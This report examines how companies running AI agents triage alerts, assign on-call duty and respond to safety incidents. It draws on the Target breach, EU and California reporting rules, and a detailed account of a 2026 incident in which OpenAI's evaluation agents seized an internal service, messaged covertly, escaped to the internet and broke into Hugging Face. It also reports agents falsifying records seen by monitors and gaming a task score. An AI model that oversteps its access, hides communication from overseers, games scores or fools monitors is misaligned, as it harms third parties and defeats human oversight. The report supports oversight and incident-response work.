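Grouping can still hide harmful failures, although it seems safer because it keeps a record. If the daily notice shows one example chosen at random from the 400 failures, it will show a harmful one about once in 11 years. Grouping can also discard details that an investigator needs later. At the supercomputing centre studied by Yang and colleagues, the monitoring software combined many connection attempts by the same outsider into one alert and left out the list of targets. Only 52% of the alerts in the later part of the study identified a target.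 When the researchers checked the full connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years, the number of targeted addresses they found rose from about 18,000 to 69,000.

Yang and colleagues also classified 2.55 million alerts about logging failures as benign triggers, more than a third of all benign triggers. At the centre, these alerts were about faults in the monitoring system, and the researchers could filter them out without inspecting each one. On an agent service, a rule that closed all such alerts would also close one caused by an agent switching off its own logging.

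Closing alerts automatically can be worse than ignoring them at random. A team might close any permission alert if the session later succeeds, assuming the agent recovered from a temporary fault. But a session can also succeed because the agent took someone else's credential, so the rule would close the alerts that matter. It would leave open the alerts from sessions in which the agent was denied access and correctly stopped.

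To separate the two, the rule would have to check how the agent recovered. It could close the alert if the user logged in and the agent continued with that user's access, and keep it open if the agent switched to a credential issued to anyone else. The software would need to identify whom each credential was issued to. The team would also need to have worked out why most of these alerts were harmless before it stopped reading them.

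## Who is on call, who owns a safety alert and who can stop an agent

When a reviewer recognises a harmful session, the agent may still be running, and the reviewer may have no authority to stop it. The response then depends on the company's on-call rota, severity scale and division of responsibilities, all of which it may have copied from the engineers who deal with outages.

### How an on-call rotation works

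The person on call must respond to pages during a set period, often a 12-hour shift or a week. The primary responder usually has a secondary, who steps in if the primary is unavailable or needs help. How quickly they must respond depends on the problem. In Google's examples, a network outage that costs revenue needs a response within five minutes, so the primary keeps a laptop within reach and coordinates closely with the secondary. A stuck batch of customer orders needs a response within 30 minutes, so the primary can still run a short errand. Failed backups for a service that hasn't launched can wait for working hours.

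The engineer reads the previous engineer's handover note at the start of a shift and writes one at the end. Most alerts have a playbook entry that gives their severity and suggests ways to limit the damage and fix the cause. Google's guidelines for one new team told engineers to reduce the impact on users first and then make sure they had fully dealt with the problem. Before going on call, the team practised tasks such as undoing a faulty software release and blocking unwanted traffic.

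Putting user impact first helps safety because it trains engineers to act before they understand the cause. An engineer who is used to rolling back a release without knowing which line of code is wrong should also be willing to stop an agent without knowing why it took a credential. But the rule can mislead when the person at risk is not a user. In the GitHub case from the first section, the user wanted a pull request, and letting the agent finish was the quickest way to get one. If the agent had stopped with a permission error, an engineer in a hurry might have restored the service by giving the agent broader access.

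### A safety signal in Evernote's severity scheme

Google's workbook includes the scheme that Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, used after moving its servers to Google's cloud.

| Level | When to deal with it | What belongs there | How people hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Immediately | Events that someone can act on at once and that affect an SLO | A page to the engineer on call |
| P2 | The next business day | Events that customers generally cannot see, or that are very limited in scope | An email to the team and a notice in a shared channel |
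| P3 | No response needed | Information, for example for capacity planning | Dashboards and routine email |

P1 and P2 events both get a ticket. After a P1 page, the engineer assesses the effect on users and assigns a severity from 1 to 3. The engineer uses a fixed list of criteria to help decide whether to escalate a severity 1 incident. If it is escalated, the company assembles a team with an incident manager, a note-taker and someone to handle communications. The engineer deals with severity 2 and 3 incidents alone.

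Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a detector on the invented service flags an agent for using somebody else's credential. An engineer could revoke the credential at once, but the service is meeting its target, so the event does not qualify as P1. It involves one session and no customer can see it, which makes it P2. The team gets an email and deals with it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Until then, the credential still works and the service runs another 2.6 million sessions. Nobody assesses the event's severity over the weekend, because Evernote does that only for events that have paged someone.

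Evernote's scheme makes sense for running servers. Its old alerts reacted to details such as a few lost network packets, and the new levels let engineers sleep while still waking them for real outages. Problems arise when a company applies the same criteria to safety alerts. The company could also classify an alert as P1 when an agent may have acted without permission and can still do damage.

Security teams often rank incidents differently. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with ten managers and eight analysts from security operations centres. One manager's team had five priority levels for attacks, with 30 minutes to contain the most urgent and 48 hours for the least urgent, and met these deadlines 87% of the time. Even the 48-hour deadline would have required action on the credential before Monday morning.

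### Three ways to divide the work

A company can send every alert to the team that builds and runs the agent, send safety alerts to a separate safety or security team, or have one on-call rotation sort all the alerts and forward them. The table shows the likely results of each option if the company makes no other arrangements.

| | Product team takes everything | Safety team takes safety alerts | One rotation sorts and forwards |
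|---|---|---|---|
| Who understands the signal? | The product team knows the agent's normal work but may mistake misconduct for a bug | The safety team recognises misconduct but may not know what the customer allowed | The sorter knows a little of both and relies on the playbook |
| Who can open the session? | The product team | The safety team, once it has access to customer data | Often only the team that receives the alert |
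| Who may stop the agent? | The product team | Often still the product team | Nobody, until a team accepts the alert |
| Who answers for lost service? | The people who made the decision | The product team, for a decision that others made | Whoever accepted the alert, or nobody in particular |

The first arrangement is the fastest because it needs no handover, and Google says many of its developer teams are on call for their own services. But the people who decide whether to stop the agent also have to explain a missed service target.

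A separate safety team does not have that conflict, but it may lack the knowledge or the power to act. The most common complaint in the interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, raised by 71% of analysts and 60% of managers who answered, was that SOCs could not see enough of the networks they were protecting. An analyst at an outsourced SOC said the team only detects incidents, so the response is as slow as the customer. A manager had equipment that detected a huge number of incidents but could not block them, because the company had not approved the money to install it differently. Alerts may also have to be handed over within the SOC, where first-tier analysts typically sort them and a second-tier analyst is needed to block an activity or deactivate an account.

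People on a sorting rotation see both kinds of alert, so they have the best chance of noticing that a quality fault and a safety incident have the same cause. They can also become overloaded. In Google's invented example from the section on thresholds, the overworked team had taken over software from more than ten developer teams. Its engineers had time to limit immediate damage but rarely to investigate properly, and some left.

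Under Evernote's arrangement with Google, events that affected a service level objective (SLO) paged both companies' engineers at the same time. An operator could likewise page the product team and the safety team together about the most serious alerts, so that neither has to forward them to the other, though this would mean waking two people.

### What it costs to stop an agent

Stopping an agent can mean cancelling one session, revoking a credential, disabling a tool such as payments, or pausing the whole service. Cancelling one session uses one of the 30,000 failures that the invented service's target permits in 30 days. Pausing the whole service for an hour interrupts or turns away about 42,000 sessions, 1.4 times the 30-day error budget.

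An operator can therefore let any reviewer cancel a single session without asking for approval, even if many of the cancellations are mistakes. At the strict setting from the section on thresholds, the detector raises 105 alerts a day, and cancelling all of those sessions would use about a tenth of the error budget. At the loose setting, it raises 1,009 alerts a day, and cancelling all of those sessions would use the whole budget. Cancelling can also do harm, for instance if the agent has taken a customer's payment but not yet placed the order.

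Pausing the whole service is a much harder decision, and an engineer who expects blame for a missed target has a reason to wait for more evidence. The company can reduce that pressure by not counting deliberate safety stops against the product team's error budget, though customers will still notice the interruption. It also has to name someone who may order a pause at any hour. If only a director can do so, the engineer on call can't pause the service while the director is asleep. The next section describes an on-call decision made on 27 June 2026, and a later one considers a rule to pause after 30 minutes.

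### The Target breach of 2013

The best-documented security case in which one team forwarded an alert and another did not act on it is the 2013 data breach at the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some details may be wrong.

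The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, apparently with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of its tills with software that copied card details. That day they also installed software on a server to send the details out. A FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts, and antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The FireEye system could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off, according to the Star Tribune, citing Bloomberg.

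A security team in Bangalore received the FireEye alerts and notified the team at Target's head office in Minneapolis, according to press reports summarised in *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014). Target later said that its security team evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow-up". Stolen data began leaving the network on 2 December. Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted them. Three days later the company removed the malicious software from nearly all its tills. The thieves had taken the details of about 40 million payment cards and the personal information of up to 70 million people.

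The alerts came on a Saturday. Under a rule like Evernote's P2, the team would not have looked at them until Monday 2 December, the day the data began to leave.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), the record of a March 2014 hearing, Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, said that the company logged more than a billion activities a day. Software reduced these to a few hundred for the security operations center, whose staff opened dozens of cases daily. The software passed on some of the intruders' activity, and staff evaluated it. The failure came when they had to decide what to do about it.

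It is unclear why they decided as they did. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff note that the FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary" and that Target's team could have taken it for a false positive if the system often raised alarms. The staff do not suggest that anyone ignored it to protect sales, although it was the weekend after Thanksgiving. Mulligan said Target was examining whether it had had "the right personnel in the right positions". The case shows that a well-equipped company can detect an intrusion, tell its head office and still not respond. It does not show how often handovers fail, because alerts that teams pass on and handle well rarely become public.

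### Where analysts and managers disagree

Kokulu and colleagues introduce their study with the Target breach and say that no outsider knows why the main SOC took no further action. The analysts and managers they interviewed disagreed in ways that could affect such decisions. Half of the analysts who answered thought their SOC's performance measures were ineffective, compared with 10% of managers. The managers relied mostly on quantities such as the number of incidents, tickets per analyst and the average time to close a case. One analyst called the number of events a useless metric because it includes false positives and mainly makes the SOC seem to be improving.

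A manager whose SOC only detects incidents said that some of its figures are inaccurate because the team hands its cases to others and waits for them to finish. On an agent service, a triage rotation could achieve excellent closing times by closing each alert when it forwards it, even if nobody had stopped the agent. Measuring the time until someone stops the agent, or confirms that it did nothing wrong, would remove the incentive to close alerts early.

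Managers were also keener on automation. Of those who answered, 78% of managers said their SOC had too little, compared with 33% of analysts. One analyst complained that management valued automation above the work itself and was getting lower quality. The two groups agreed about false positives, which 15 of the 18 participants said were not a major problem. That is hard to reconcile with the complaints that Alahmadi and colleagues heard from analysts. Because there were so few participants, and not all of them answered every question, the percentages do little more than suggest where managers and analysts may disagree.

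### When reporting deadlines begin

Laws in Europe and California require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, not when it happens.

| Rule | Who must report | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
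| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The signatory becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect yet because *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, postpones the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It is uncertain what providers have to report before those dates. The Act's chapter on general-purpose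 models, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code sets specific deadlines for these reports.

Article 73 also limits what the engineer on call may do. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not conduct an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Cancelling a session probably wouldn't break this rule, but rewriting the agent's instructions to see whether the fault disappears might. A playbook could require engineers to save the session and the agent's configuration before they change anything.

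The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A business that only runs an agent on such a model has no duty to report under it. The bill also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The GitHub case would not qualify, and neither would most of the harmful sessions on the invented service.

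These deadlines don't help if the company never finds the incident. On the invented service, random review would take about 1,000 days on average to find one, and a 15-day deadline would start only then. By itself, a reporting duty that begins when a company learns of an incident gives the company a reason not to look, because an operator that looked harder would have more to report and might appear more dangerous than a competitor that hadn't looked at all.

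It can also give staff a reason to leave an alert unclassified, because neither law defines whose knowledge counts. If a 15-day rule had applied to Target, the report would have been due on 15 December counting from the alerts in Bangalore, or on 27 December counting from the Justice Department's call. A company can settle the question for itself by recording who decides whether an alert is an incident, and by what deadline.

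Other duties encourage companies to monitor their systems. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform in use, although this duty, too, depends on the postponed definition. In California, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. A violation can cost up to $1 million. These developers write the framework themselves, however, so a developer that promised little monitoring could comply while doing little.

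Avoiding knowledge of incidents is also risky for a provider because people outside the monitoring team may learn of them or report them. Under Article 73, the provider's reporting deadline can start running when a customer learns of an incident. California accepts incident reports from the public through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on the investigation. How much pressure this creates depends on what the authorities do with the information. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the consequences of the reports as unclear.

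These arguments about incentives are still largely untested in practice. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it reviewed. A low number could mean that few incidents happened or that few companies looked for them, so the summary would be more informative if developers also disclosed how many sessions they monitored and how.

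## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in internal evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and were not working for customers. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards, and most of the agents ran on a research model that it did not intend to release. The case is therefore only an analogy for deployed agents.

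The analogy with deployed agents is weaker for the agents' behaviour than for the staff's response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But staff handled the warnings much as they would at any company that runs agents. Security tools raised alerts, on-call staff assessed them, and engineers had to keep a shared service running.

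The evaluation, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that were stuck used this service to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. Agents had first done both in May, during training.

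### What staff noticed and what they decided

In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI gives a dated account of the agents' actions and the staff's responses.

| Date | What the agents had done | What staff noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no decision |
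| 27 June | Taken administrator control of the package service the day before | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5 July | Overloaded the package service, which failed late on 4 July | Responders to an alert found that someone had taken over the service | Staff repaired and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
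| 8–13 July | Regained internet access, then broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July | OpenAI reports no alert | None |
| 19 July | Taken administrator control of the rebuilt service on 13 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the service | Staff began stopping the evaluations |

The first warning came about six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI does not name the team that saw the messages and the internet access, or say whom the team told.

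On 27 June, the responders established that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the network. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff then advised against stopping the run, or say who had the final decision. Staff may have taken the alert for a benign trigger (an accurate alert about harmless activity), because network scans are unsurprising in an evaluation that asks agents to hack. But the agents' permission to attack an assigned target did not extend to OpenAI's internal network.

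Staff opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt service online less than five and a half hours later. They removed a shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight that night, agents reached the internet again, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board.

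OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware at that time of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. They lacked information that one team had seen in May and on-call responders had found only eight days earlier.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By the time OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

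The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

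### Which explanations fit the record

There is good evidence that responsibility for the warnings was divided. The team that saw the behaviour in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July each had part of the information. A forbidden internet connection, a network scan and an overloaded server are easier to dismiss separately than together. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents. It plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who may pause an activity or approve restarting it. The power to approve a restart matters here because the evaluations had stopped by 6 July and somebody allowed them to resume.

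The record also supports the explanation that staff treated the events of early July as an infrastructure fault, although they did open a security incident and recognised that someone had taken administrator control. They repaired the service and closed off particular routes, but did not address why agents had attacked the service. The research model had trained during the weeks when the message board existed, so agents running on it could look for another way to communicate once staff had removed the board. OpenAI says it did not yet understand the wider implications for containing the agents or for their alignment, meaning whether they pursue what their developers intend.

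Stopping the run on 27 June might have changed little if OpenAI had later started another with the same model and a similar setup. Missing the chance to ask why the agents were communicating and what else they had done probably mattered more. The agents had taken control of the package service the day before the alert, but OpenAI describes finding this only on 5 July.

OpenAI missed the second round of activity, from 8 to 13 July, partly because of gaps in monitoring coverage. The company had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its important training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI says they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". There was plenty in the agents' reasoning for such a monitor to detect. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was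 "arguably unauthorized". *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That criticism is fair for July, but missing monitors cannot explain the decision of 27 June, when staff had an alert and a largely correct account of its cause.

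Task scores could not replace these monitors. When OpenAI reviewed past training, it found an agent that had been asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Training then reinforced the behaviour. Like the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o case, the score rewarded conduct that a safety reviewer would have wanted to stop.

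The technical report does not show that the responders were overloaded. OpenAI does not say how many alerts they received, how many people were on duty or how long each investigation took. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, the last at about 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The timing is a reason to ask about staffing, but it is not evidence of fatigue. Staff did investigate the 27 June alert, and they found its source.

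The outage is a clear example of reliability work helping safety. The agents had controlled the package service for more than a week when it failed, and engineers discovered this while restoring it. The security alert of 27 June had not led to that discovery. However, the agents were exposed because they overloaded the service with traffic. OpenAI reports no similar outage between 8 and 13 July, and the next discovery did not come until the security alert on 19 July. OpenAI's customers would not have noticed anything either, because the incident did not affect the availability or function of its products.

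Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the observation in May and the alert in June among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Two documents that OpenAI published on the same day differ on this point. The technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". Only the blog post's wording concedes that staff ought to have acted differently on the information they had at the time. The blog post also names weaknesses in responding to and escalating early signs as a contributing cause. The technical report says OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

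### OpenAI's claim about its current monitors

OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring reasoning had been running, it would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents reached the internet a little over three days before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers, and they discussed at length what they were doing. A monitor could have missed the first two days of this and still given a day's warning.

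However, OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what the agents had done. It had improved its monitors' recall specifically for the kinds of behaviour in this incident when it reviewed past runs, and it does not say how much of that improvement went into the system it now uses. If much of it did, catching the same incident shows that the company has learned to recognise this behaviour, but is weaker evidence that it would catch an agent that causes harm in some other way. A better test would use incidents that played no part in developing the monitor.

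OpenAI also gives no false positive rate for the monitor on these evaluations. The outside investigators put the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands. If there were 30,000, and the monitor sent staff a false page for one in every 1,000, the team would have received 30 false pages along with the real one. The monitor on OpenAI's internal coding agents raised moderate alerts in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, a rate that would produce fewer than three alerts for 30,000 agents. But ExploitGym agents routinely discuss breaking into computers, which coding agents seldom have a legitimate reason to do.

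Staff would also have had to act on a page. On 27 June, they learned of related activity 14 days before the intrusion and let the evaluation continue. The monitor could have made that alert clearer by showing them the agents' stated intentions, which are harder to mistake for routine activity than a network scan. On 19 July, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluations, so a day's notice would have been enough if they had responded the same way. OpenAI has since changed its rules for responding to such pages, as the next section describes.

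Agents also experimented with falsifying the record that a monitor would read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports findings from an investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. All of these were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's account, because METR was working from what it understood to be the real transcripts. Falsified records would be a more serious problem for a monitor that relied only on recorded actions, because it would miss the reasoning in which the agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the evaluation's scoring program.

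### What the outside investigators could examine

METR tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research works on keeping AI systems under control. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

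OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models and their instructions, actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover how effective the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation were. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their scope. Their findings therefore provide independent evidence about what the agents did, but the public record on the warning in May, the decision of 27 June and the claim about current monitors rests on OpenAI's account.

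The transcripts were too long to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice their mistakes. METR says that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and that the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. METR says that, apart from the cases it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

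According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers conducting a full investigation to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, which could take weeks or months. The investigators of this incident spoke to nine researchers in some depth but could not run the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

### What other reviews found

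Evidence that agents exceeded their permissions had accumulated before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's system cards, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 happened during real use, which makes them more relevant to deployed agents than a hacking test is.

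No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them "if applied". It was not applied to OpenAI's evaluations in July. The collection is biased towards incidents that leave evidence, because one that escaped every monitor would be unlikely to appear in it. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or chosen not to report them. The four companies could also redact information and could have left the assessment without public notice.

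OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 runs from its own past cybersecurity evaluations, and it found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. According to PBS, two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the activity, so waiting for complaints would not have revealed those break-ins. Random sampling would probably have missed all three. If each break-in happened in a single run, a 1% sample would have had about a 3% chance of including any of them.

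In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation, Anthropic came across a set that its first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found only the same four incidents.

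The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar problem on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had proposed malicious code to a real software project, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A project maintainer had already rejected the code. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

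AISI stopped its evaluation much faster than OpenAI did on 19 July. It had fewer runs to deal with, and OpenAI's announcement a week earlier had given AISI's staff good reason to take such an alert seriously. But the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone at AISI noticed it. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It is now checking past evaluations for similar cases.

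The largest figure comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 26 September. According to unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including attempts to leave test environments and avoid monitors. Some episodes happened in internal tests and others in the real world. The total includes both successful and failed attempts, some of them from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misconduct. Most episodes caused no known real-world harm.

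The figure cannot show how often deployed agents misbehave. Mills notes that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so bad behaviour in a small percentage of them can produce tens of thousands of episodes. The sources also do not say how many episodes triggered an alert at the time. They say the episodes were surfacing through internal assessments of models and investigations into past behaviour, which suggests that the companies found at least some of them only by going back to look.

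## Ways to protect rare safety signals, and what they cost

Searching old transcripts, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after July 2026, mostly finds harm too late to stop it. Operators have five main ways to catch more of it in time. Each takes staff time, slows the ordinary service or reduces the work it completes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Remedy | Loss it is meant to prevent | Evidence so far |
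|---|---|---|
| Reserved review time | Urgent quality work crowds out safety alerts | Untested for agents; simulations of related methods |
| Fixed rules on consequential actions | A harmful session falls outside the sample or gets a low score | Benchmarks, and daily use at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Planted test cases | Nobody notices that a detector or reviewer has begun to miss harm | Routine in airports; a few tests with coding agents |
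| Triage by AI models | Real alerts wait unread behind false ones | Many benchmark studies, few from working security teams |
| Pausing by default | A harmful agent keeps running while staff decide | An OpenAI rule of August 2026; no published results |

### Reserved review time

When quality and safety monitoring share a review queue, one bad software release can fill it with complaints for a week. An operator can reserve part of each day's review time for safety work. The next table divides the invented operator's 100 daily readings between a random sample, which measures quality, and the strict detector's queue, where 5 of the 105 daily alerts are real. It assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful session they open.

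| Random sample per day | Safety alerts per day | Margin on 90% satisfaction after 30 days | Average wait to see a fault that affects 1 session in 1,000 | Harmful sessions found in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.1 points | 10 days | 0.03 |
| 80 | 20 | 1.2 points | 13 days | 29 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.5 points | 20 days | 71 |
| 20 | 80 | 2.4 points | 50 days | 114 |

The first 20 readings find about one harmful session a day and make the quality team's estimate only 0.1 points less precise. Later readings reduce precision more, particularly if the quality team wants to compare different kinds of task. With 20 random readings a day and ten kinds of task, it would have 60 sessions of each kind after a month, and a margin of error of about 7.6 points for each.

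Reserving hours for safety review is safer than reserving a number of sessions, because a reviewer may have to find out who owned a credential or what a customer had allowed. If a safety alert takes three times as long as an ordinary session, reviewers can cover about 17 alerts in half a working day instead of 50, and they will find 24 harmful sessions a month. On a service with less harm, the safety reviewers will sometimes have nothing urgent to read. They could then open lower-scoring alerts, which is the only way to learn whether the threshold is too high, but a manager with a backlog of complaints will want to spend those hours on the complaints.

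The closest evidence comes from research on choosing which alerts to review when analysts have limited time. Ndichu and colleagues list two such studies that used simulated queues and a third that used a security team's real alert logs and reported a more efficient queue. All three studies are about choosing among security alerts, not dividing time between security and quality, so the main support for a reserve is still arithmetic like that in the table.

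### Fixed rules on consequential actions

Reserved review time doesn't help with sessions that never reach the queue. To cover those, an operator can write a short list of consequential actions, such as deleting data, moving money or using a new credential, and have software check every session for them, regardless of the sampling rate or the detector's score. The software can then record the action, alert someone, ask the user or block it.

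Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without review. A classifier, which is itself an AI model, checks most other actions against more than 20 default rules before they happen. These rules forbid, for example, mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logging, and searching through stored credentials for a usable one, which would cover the GitHub case. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence it. It can therefore catch a harmful action even if the agent hides its intentions, while a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may catch a harmful plan behind actions that look ordinary.

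OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. Its documentation says that a second model reviews requests such as edits outside permitted folders, visits to new websites and network connections that the current policy blocks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures from use inside the company. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the agent's sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. The reviewing model examined the other 720 and denied seven. In four cases the agent then found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user.

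These systems depend on judgement, and they miss some dangerous actions. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions collected from its employees' real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In an outside stress test that used deliberately vague instructions, the system allowed 81% of the actions that the testers considered unsafe, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Of the 253 actions in the test, 93 never reached the classifier. This is a second-hand summary of a small test in which another AI model did much of the labelling, but it suggests that the 17% miss rate may not hold for ambiguous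 requests.

A rule that needs no judgement can do better at catching harm. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor that enforces a written policy by watching the requests a coding agent's programs make to the operating system. It blocked all 344 harmful test runs within its scope, but also 4.7% of the harmless ones. The policy also forbade background processes and any use of databases, which many real tasks require. Some of the monitor's mistakes are hard to avoid. For example, if an agent runs a text search across a folder that contains a secret file, the monitor treats the secret as read and blocks what the agent does next.

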